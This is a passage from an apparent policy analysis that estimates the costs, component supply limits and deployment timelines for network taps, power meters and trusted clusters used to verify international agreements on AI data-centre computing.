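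The FPGA estimate is also untested, because Amodo Design has so far hashed live traffic only with a server. Eight such servers, at 400 Gb/s each, could handle the 3 Tb/s that Cankaya allows for a unit's storage traffic. They would be cheaper than six FPGAs only if each cost less than about $3,750, which is unlikely for a 32-core server with a fast network card.

The network operator RETN says optical-networking prices have risen about 50% since the start of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects 800 Gb/s transceivers to fall in price by less than 10% in 2027 and 1.6 Tb/s models to stay above $700, according to 卜, in *高盛大幅上修27/28年光模块需求*. A proposed US ban on new Chinese transceivers could raise prices further, as Li (2026) reported in August in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center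 build-out*. Another 50% increase would still raise the cost of the basic system by less than a third of one percent of the hardware cost.

### Costs beyond the parts

Cankaya's figures cover materials only and exclude the physical security needed to stop a Prover from bypassing the taps. Baker and colleagues list further work, including tamper-proof enclosures, trusted clusters, and the manufacture and installation of sensors. Few of these items have published prices, so most of the figures below are rough estimates based on stated assumptions.

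**Design.** Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. For comparison, Hedgehog, a networking vendor, estimates $534,000 in labour to design a large AI network. A product ready for deployment would need far more engineering and testing. If that work cost $50 million, it would add $250 per GPU at one site with 200,000 GPUs, or $25 per GPU if ten sites of that size shared the cost.

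**Security vetting.** Laboratories that took apart 15 edge taps per month would use up $1.06 million of parts per year, at $5,900 per tap for an FPGA and two transceivers. That is more than the site's original edge taps cost. Over five years, the parts would cost about $25 per GPU. Destroying another 300 FPGAs per year from the other taps would raise the five-year cost to about $65 per GPU. Neither figure includes the laboratories' own work, which could easily cost more than the parts.

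**Enclosures.** Every $1,000 spent on enclosing a server adds $125 per GPU. At $2,500 per server, enclosures alone would take up the 1% allowance.

**Installation labour.** Suppose a technician costs $100 per hour and takes 15 minutes to fit a tap. If one ready-made tap covers all the fibres in a scale-out link, fitting 256 of them costs $25 per GPU. If the technician has to splice all 2,048 fibres separately, labour rises to $200 per GPU, twice the cost of the sampling equipment. Ready-made taps save labour but may need extra connectors, which use up some of the link's spare light.

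**Downtime.** The unit in Cankaya's example earns $100,000 per day, so taking it offline costs $390 per GPU per day. One lost day would cost more than all the parts in the basic system. The $390 figure may be too high, because it assumes 50 billion tokens per day, while the throughput in Cankaya's traffic estimate gives only 33 billion, which would reduce the loss to $260 per GPU. An operator that can move the work elsewhere, or install the taps during planned maintenance, would lose much less. If the site loses its value evenly over five years, an idle day wastes about $25 per GPU.

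**Spares.** If the taps failed at the rate Google reports for its optical links, about 1.5% a year, a stock of spares worth 10% of the parts would be ample for five years. The stock would cost $25 to $50 per GPU.

**Inspectors.** Scher and Thiergart think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them, although inspectors would be more likely to install their own cameras. Staff would cost more than cameras. Staffing five posts around the clock takes about 25 people. At an assumed $200,000 per person per year, that comes to $125 per GPU over five years, or $250 per GPU for ten posts.

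**The trusted analysis cluster** would cost about $20 per monitored GPU, at the site's average price, if each of the three sets of computers that Cankaya proposes had four eight-GPU servers. If exact reruns required a full 256-GPU unit in each set, it would cost $180 per monitored GPU.

The Prover could instead use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a declared model produced an answer without revealing the model or the data. This would remove the need for a shared cluster but take much more computing. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* estimates that, for a model with 13 billion parameters, 100 GPUs could produce enough proofs each day to show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of a 200,000-GPU site's work broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need 1,000 GPUs, at about $230 per monitored GPU. Making the limit ten times stricter as well would take 10,000 GPUs,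 or 5% of the site, and cost about $2,300 per monitored GPU.

**Stored data.** Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year's edge traffic from 100,000 GPUs would require €22.5 million of hard drives. That is about $260 per GPU, nearly 60 times the cost of the edge taps. Compressing the records a hundredfold would cut the storage cost to about $3 per GPU. Samples from the scale-out links accumulate even faster. At a sampling rate of 0.01%, storing a week of samples would cost about $130 per GPU, and storing a month would cost about $540. Sampling at a hundredth of that rate would cut the cost of storing a month to about $5 per GPU, but would detect less.

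Over five years, with one day of downtime and without the laboratories' work or enclosures, these costs come to:

| Cost per GPU | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Design | $25 | $250 |
| Devices destroyed in inspections | $25 | $65 |
| Installation labour | $25 | $200 |
| Downtime | $25 | $390 |
| Spares | $25 | $50 |
| Inspectors | $125 | $250 |
| Trusted cluster | $20 | $180 |
| One year of edge records | $3 | $260 |
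| One month of scale-out samples | $5 | $540 |
| Total | about $280 | about $2,190 |

The parts would total about $550 to $2,700 per GPU, or 1.8 to 8.7% of the hardware cost. The whole site would cost $110 million to $540 million to equip. Even under favourable assumptions, the full system would exceed the 1% target. The high estimate is within Cankaya's later 10% ceiling, but would exceed it if the storage taps also had to work at full speed and every DR4 fibre needed a switch input.

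Meeting the 5% target depends mostly on operating decisions. The high estimate would fall to about $1,450 per GPU, or 4.7%, if the operator installed the taps during planned maintenance, compressed the edge records and kept scale-out samples for only a week, and if ten sites shared the design cost.

A system with only edge taps and rack meters would cost much less, between $235 and $1,010 per GPU, or 0.8 to 3.3% of the hardware cost. This includes the design, inspection, guards, trusted cluster and edge records that the system would still need. The edge taps would account for only $4 to $16 per GPU.

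## How long production and installation would take

Edge taps and rack meters would be among the quickest and cheapest devices to make, because a large site needs so few of them. A site with 200,000 GPUs would need about 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers for its edge taps, even with the hundredfold allowance for extra traffic. It would also need about 3,100 rack meters, at one for every eight servers. Taps inside the building would require far more parts, because every 256-GPU unit has hundreds of links of its own.

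### How many devices the world would need

Cankaya's research note estimates worldwide demand from a stock of 15 million *H100 equivalents*, a measure that converts every AI chip into the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same computing. Treating each equivalent as one GPU gives

15 million ÷ 256 ≈ 58,600 units

Each unit gets 256 splitters, one optical switch and one FPGA for its scale-out links, and 64 splitters, 64 receivers and three to six FPGAs for its storage network. If the existing fibre doesn't suit splitters, the operator also has to replace 512 transceivers on the scale-out links and 128 on the storage network.

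The note's totals are nearly seven times larger than this arithmetic gives. They include 390,600 optical switches, one per unit, enough for 100 million chips. The note mentions 100 million as a forecast for 2027, so Cankaya probably multiplied by the forecast instead of the current stock. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also predicts 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027.

The stock in late 2026 is probably between the two figures. The lower one matches Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which put the total above 15 million. Epoch published the data on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Its Nvidia figures stop in October 2025, according to Epoch's methodology.

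Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which means that buyers added about 10 million H100 equivalents that year, and that these additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If additions grew as fast again in 2026, they would come to 27 million and bring the stock to 42 million. At AI 2027's slower growth rate of 2.25 times per year, the stock would reach 34 million. The table uses 40 million for the end of 2026:

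| Part | Per unit | 15 million chips | 40 million chips | Printed totals (fit 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-out splitters | 256 | 15 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Scale-out optical switches | 1 | 58,600 | 156,000 | 390,600 |
| Scale-out FPGAs | 1 | 58,600 | 156,000 | 390,600 |
| Storage splitters | 64 | 3.75 million | 10 million | 25 million |
| Storage receivers | 64 | 3.75 million | 10 million | 25 million |
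| Storage FPGAs | 3–6 | 0.18–0.35 million | 0.47–0.94 million | 1.17–2.35 million |
| Replacement transceivers, both networks | up to 640 | up to 37.5 million | up to 100 million | up to 250 million |

The two networks together need 0.23 to 0.41 million FPGAs for 15 million chips, and 0.63 to 1.09 million for 40 million.

The totals for 40 million chips are too high if newer chips need fewer links for the same computing. The Decoder reports that the B300, a much faster chip than the H100, now brings in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, and Cankaya notes that link speeds are growing more slowly than computing power. If the average chip installed in 2026 does the work of two H100s, the 25 million H100 equivalents added that year are 12.5 million chips, leaving about 27.5 million chips to monitor worldwide instead of 40 million. Some of these are Google TPUs, whose networks have a different layout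 and would need a separate parts list.

The totals are too low where the links use DR4 transceivers, because each unit would then need 2,048 scale-out splitters and eight optical switches. For 40 million chips, that is 320 million splitters and 1.25 million switches.

### Which parts would run short

Cankaya collected production figures and forecasts from market researchers. The table compares them with the demand from 40 million chips, assuming one splitter per link and one optical switch per unit:

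| Part | Number needed | Estimated output in 2026 | Demand as a share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGAs | 0.63–1.09 million | 2 million | 31–55% |
| Signal processors for the storage receivers | 10 million | 65 million | 15% |
| Splitters | 50 million | more than 67 million | less than 75% |
| Optical switches | 156,000 | 22,000 | about 700% |
| Replacement transceivers | up to 100 million | 71 million | up to 140% |

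Most of the output figures are rough. Cankaya found no public figures for FPGA unit sales but inferred from revenue that they are probably in the low millions, so the table uses 2 million. The figures for signal processors and optical switches are based on assumed steady growth from a past figure to a 2029 forecast. Processors rise from 42 million in 2024 to 127 million, and switches from 10,000 in 2023 to 50,000. The splitter figure is only the average yearly demand of one company, China Mobile. The transceiver figure is a forecast of 49 million modules at 800 Gb/s and 22 million at 1.6 Tb/s.

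A verification programme would have to share this output with existing customers. If it received a tenth of each year's production, the lead time would be about 18 months for the signal processors, three to five and a half years for the FPGAs, 14 years for a full set of replacement transceivers and 70 years for the optical switches. Even a tenth may have been hard to obtain in 2026, given the price rises that the network operator RETN reported.

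Edge taps covering 40 million chips would need about 30,000 FPGAs and 60,000 transceivers. A tenth of world FPGA output would supply the FPGAs in two months, or in seven months if the Secure Gateway Device needs four per link. Parts supply would not delay the taps for long, and approval of the finished device would probably take longer.

FPGAs are the scarcest part of the storage taps. Cankaya suggests replacing them with custom chips at high volume, which would relieve the shortage but require a new design and new vetting. Without the rule against using all the storage links at once, each unit would need 25 to 50 FPGAs, and covering 40 million AI chips would take two to four years of the world's FPGA output.

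**Scale-out taps.** The bottleneck is the optical switch. To supply 156,000 switches in two years while still serving existing customers, manufacturers would have to make about 100,000 per year, four and a half times their estimated output in 2026. According to Cankaya's research note, manufacturers already struggle to meet demand, yet output is limited mainly by a lack of demand. Both could be true if the factories are small because the market was small until recently. Supply would then be tight at first but could grow quickly once large orders arrived. Consistent with this, the research firm Cignal AI raised its estimate of the 2029 market by about 40% during 2025.

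A sampling switch also has an easier task than the switches in Google's pods, because it only has to connect one chosen link to a recorder, while Google's connect many pairs of fibres at the same time. Manufacturers outside the data-centre market might therefore be able to supply it. If they can't, production could take seven years. That would be too slow to cover the chips in use today, since Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years.

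The figure of 100 million replacement transceivers is a worst case in which every tapped link needs new modules. Many links already use single-mode fibre, and Cankaya expects future networks to use little else. An agreement could also ease the shortage by pausing the construction of data centres, which would free the transceivers intended for them to be used as replacements. If construction continued, builders could choose suitable fibre from the start.

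Lasers are a constraint only for replacement transceivers and the active taps at the edge, because a passive tap's recorder receives light but doesn't send any back into the link. A DR4 transceiver sends four signals, so 100 million of them could contain up to 400 million lasers, though designs that share one laser among several signals would need fewer. Single-mode lasers are also harder to make in bulk than multimode lasers, which manufacturers can test before cutting the wafer into separate lasers.

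**Power meters.** To monitor the power use of 40 million chips, a Verifier would need about 625,000 rack meters, 5 million server meters or 40 million chip sensors. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that mass-producing sensors for high-performance AI chips could take "many months or a couple years", assuming the world had a few million such chips. The stock of chips has since grown so much that their estimate now fits the 5 million server meters better than the 40 million chip sensors.

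An agreement might begin with far fewer chips. Ten sites with 200,000 GPUs each would have about 7,800 units in total. These would need one optical switch each, or a third of the estimated output in 2026. They would also need 31,000 to 55,000 FPGAs, less than 3% of a year's output, and at most 5 million replacement transceivers, about 7% of a year's output. At that scale, only optical switches are likely to run short. If the links used DR4, the ten sites would need about 62,000 switches, nearly three years of estimated output.

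### Fitting the taps

A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 200,000 scale-out links. Suppose a technician needs 15 minutes to disconnect a link, fit a ready-made tap, clean the connectors and test the result. With 100 technicians working eight-hour shifts, the job takes

200,000 × 0.25 hours ÷ (100 × 8 hours per day) ≈ 63 working days

or about three months. If one link in a hundred then fails its test and takes another two hours to repair, the work takes five days longer. The storage network has a quarter as many links to tap and would take 16 days.

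Eight of these technicians could finish the scale-out links of one unit in a day, so each unit would lose one day of work. With the whole crew working, about 12 of the site's 780 units would be out of service at any time, and more than 98% of the GPUs could keep running. A training job that uses every unit would be disrupted more, because it would have to stop or run without the missing units.

If the technicians had to splice all eight fibres of every link separately, at 15 minutes each, the same crew would need 500 working days, or two years, and a crew of 200 would still need a year. Ready-made taps for eight fibres would avoid this delay.

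The edge has few devices, but each takes longer to install. An active tap needs power, an enclosure, connections to both sides' equipment and a test of what happens when it fails. If a team of four can install one tap a day, ten teams would install 150 taps in three weeks.

Installing 40 million scale-out taps worldwide, at 15 minutes each, would take 10 million hours. If each technician spent 1,600 hours a year on the work, the job would need about 6,250 technicians for one year. Each side would also want to watch the work. Two inspectors for every ten technicians would mean another 1,250 people, all of whom both governments would have to be willing to let into the buildings. Recruiting and clearing the inspectors could take longer than training the technicians.

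Builders could avoid much of this work by installing splitters in data centres during construction. Epoch AI estimates that two thirds of the computing in place at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. If growth continued at that rate, a rule that applied only to new buildings could cover most of the world's computing within a year or two. Splitters contain no electronics, so builders could install them long before the recorder's design was finished. But the rule would do little under an agreement that stopped construction, because nearly all the chips would then be in buildings without splitters.

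### From prototype to approved device

Only small-scale prototypes exist. In the second half of 2026, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described a pilot, which the firm was still building, that combines network taps with reruns of declared work on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to take a few months to demonstrate their gateway. More money may become available. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

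Adversarial testing would probably take longer than building the prototype. Lucid Computing allows 18 months for its testbed of only two servers. Two rival states would have to do similar work on a device that neither side's engineers fully trust, and might have to repeat part of it whenever the device changes.

The table gives rough time ranges for equipping ten sites of 200,000 GPUs each. The vetting ranges are based on Lucid Computing's schedule, and the production and installation ranges on the calculations above. They assume that both governments give the work high priority and that each scale-out switch can serve a whole unit.

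| Step, in months | Edge taps | Storage taps | Scale-out taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 3–6 | 3–6 | 6–12 |
| Finished design | 6–12 | 6–12 | 9–18 |
| Vetting and attack tests | 12–24 | 12–24 | 12–24 |
| Production | 1–3 | 3–9 | 9–18 |
| Installation | 1–2 | 1–3 | 3–12 |
| Total, one step after another | 23–47 | 25–54 | 39–84 |
| Total, with overlaps | 16–32 | 16–33 | 21–48 |
| Likely bottleneck | Vetting | Vetting | Optical switches |

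In the overlapping schedule, vetting starts as soon as the prototype works. Engineers finish the design and factories make the parts while vetting continues, and installation starts when both sides approve the device. On this schedule, edge and storage taps would take roughly one and a half to three years, and scale-out taps two to four.

FPGAs make this overlap possible. Their circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, so if attackers find a flaw in the hashing logic, it can usually be fixed without making a new chip. This lets a factory build the boards before the final configuration exists. With a custom chip, each correction would require another round of manufacturing. Using FPGAs for the first few sites and custom chips later would avoid much of the delay, but both sides would have to vet two devices.

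Ordering early risks wasting parts if the tests reveal a flaw in the board itself. The parts for ten sites' edge taps cost about $9 million, which governments could easily afford to lose. Scale-out sampling for the same sites would put about $200 million at risk, so a more cautious programme might wait for the first test results before ordering optical switches.

Recording can start before the trusted cluster is ready, because the Verifier can challenge a hash months later. The cluster could take longer than the taps. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to six years for a mutually trusted data centre and one to five years for a system that reruns samples of declared work. But unchecked samples from the scale-out links would soon fill the available drives in the meantime.

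Governments in a hurry could also install edge taps before vetting ends. Building a prototype, finishing the design and installing the taps in sequence would take about 10 to 20 months, with production running alongside the design work. The Prover would have to accept that the device might still have undiscovered flaws, though it could protect itself by checking every hash before passing it on. The Verifier would have to accept that early records might be less reliable.

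### Mass production and approval in other fields

The optics industry shows how quickly factories can respond to demand. Cankaya cites shipments of more than 20 million transceivers at 400 and 800 Gb/s in 2024, and under the forecast of 71 million faster modules for 2026, volumes would more than triple in two years. Forecasters were slow to anticipate this growth. In September 2024, the research firm LightCounting expected shipments of 1.6 Tb/s modules to reach 10 million per year within four years of their introduction. In November 2025, the brokerage CMBI forecast 22 million of them for 2026.

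These manufacturers were expanding production of a familiar kind of product for customers who had already promised to buy it. A tap's splitters, receivers and FPGAs are similar enough for the comparison to be valid. The finished tap has no such customers, so governments would have to place orders large enough to justify new production lines.

Deutsche Börse installed its capture devices more slowly, at ten per month. At that rate, installing the 150 edge taps at a single AI site would take 15 months. But Deutsche Börse had to protect live trading and had no treaty deadline. A government programme with ten teams could probably work much faster, though the example suggests that an operator would not choose that pace itself.

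In nuclear arms control, approval has been much slower than manufacture. Cankaya reports that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and more factories would not have helped them. The estimate of one to two years for vetting is plausible only because each side checks the other's chips from outside. It would be far too short if two states insisted on a network tap that both could trust outright.

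Even with that approach, each side would have to find its own source of chips it trusts. A state that already has a trusted supply of optical receivers could start immediately, but others could need years to secure one unless they relied on several independent suppliers or accepted more risk.

### Published timetables

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues give one of the shortest estimates, writing that external devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. They reason that such devices have narrow purposes and don't need the most advanced chips, so rivals could even make them together in older factories. But they expect new mechanisms inside AI chips to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing.

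A first batch of edge taps could plausibly take several months, but a system that has been through serious attack tests would take longer. Harack and colleagues leave open how long it would take to deploy network traffic recorders at scale. They expect the whole verification system, including the data centre that checks the records, to take "a few years" of serious effort. In their summary table, they rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of such effort.

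Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years for sensors that measure what chips are doing. They give two estimates for interconnect limits. One is less than a year, and the other, which covers rearranging the network and monitoring it with inspections and cameras, is one to two years. They estimate two to five years for FlexHEGs. They think one version that fits beside existing chips could be ready for retrofitting in less than two years, but that estimate covers only design and testing, while the others also include implementation.

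For their estimates, Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also assume that governments would have no trouble finding the thousands of people needed for the work. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their numbers. With less political support, the upper ends of the ranges are more realistic.

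Cankaya proposes introducing taps in phases. Edge taps come first because few are needed. Storage taps follow over "perhaps months if urgent, or one year". Scale-out taps take several years, or less in an emergency, while factories increase production of optical switches and suitable transceivers. This order matches the supply figures, but the phases appear to include only production and installation, not vetting. Adding one to two years of attack tests would bring the storage phase close to the range in the table.

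Cankaya's later system overview sets a target of weeks or months as a requirement for choosing a design, not as a prediction. A stockpile of vetted devices could meet that target at the edge of a few large sites. The target could not be met for 156,000 scale-out switches unless governments had ordered them years in advance.

Copper taps would be installed last. Cankaya expects it to take a year or more before manufacturing can begin, and vetting, production and replacing parts in working racks would add to that. If each of these steps took the minimum estimated for scale-out taps, copper taps would take about three years in total, or a little over two if production overlapped with vetting. By then, operators might already be retiring some of the racks.

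An agreement that had to start sooner could rely on inspections instead of new devices. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras right away. They estimate that inspectors could begin reviewing the code of AI projects within one to two years, though this would put the owner's secrets at considerable risk. If an agreement requires chips to stay idle, the simplest check is to disconnect the building from its main and backup power supplies. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take less than a year to arrange, and an ordinary electricity meter could help confirm that the power is off.
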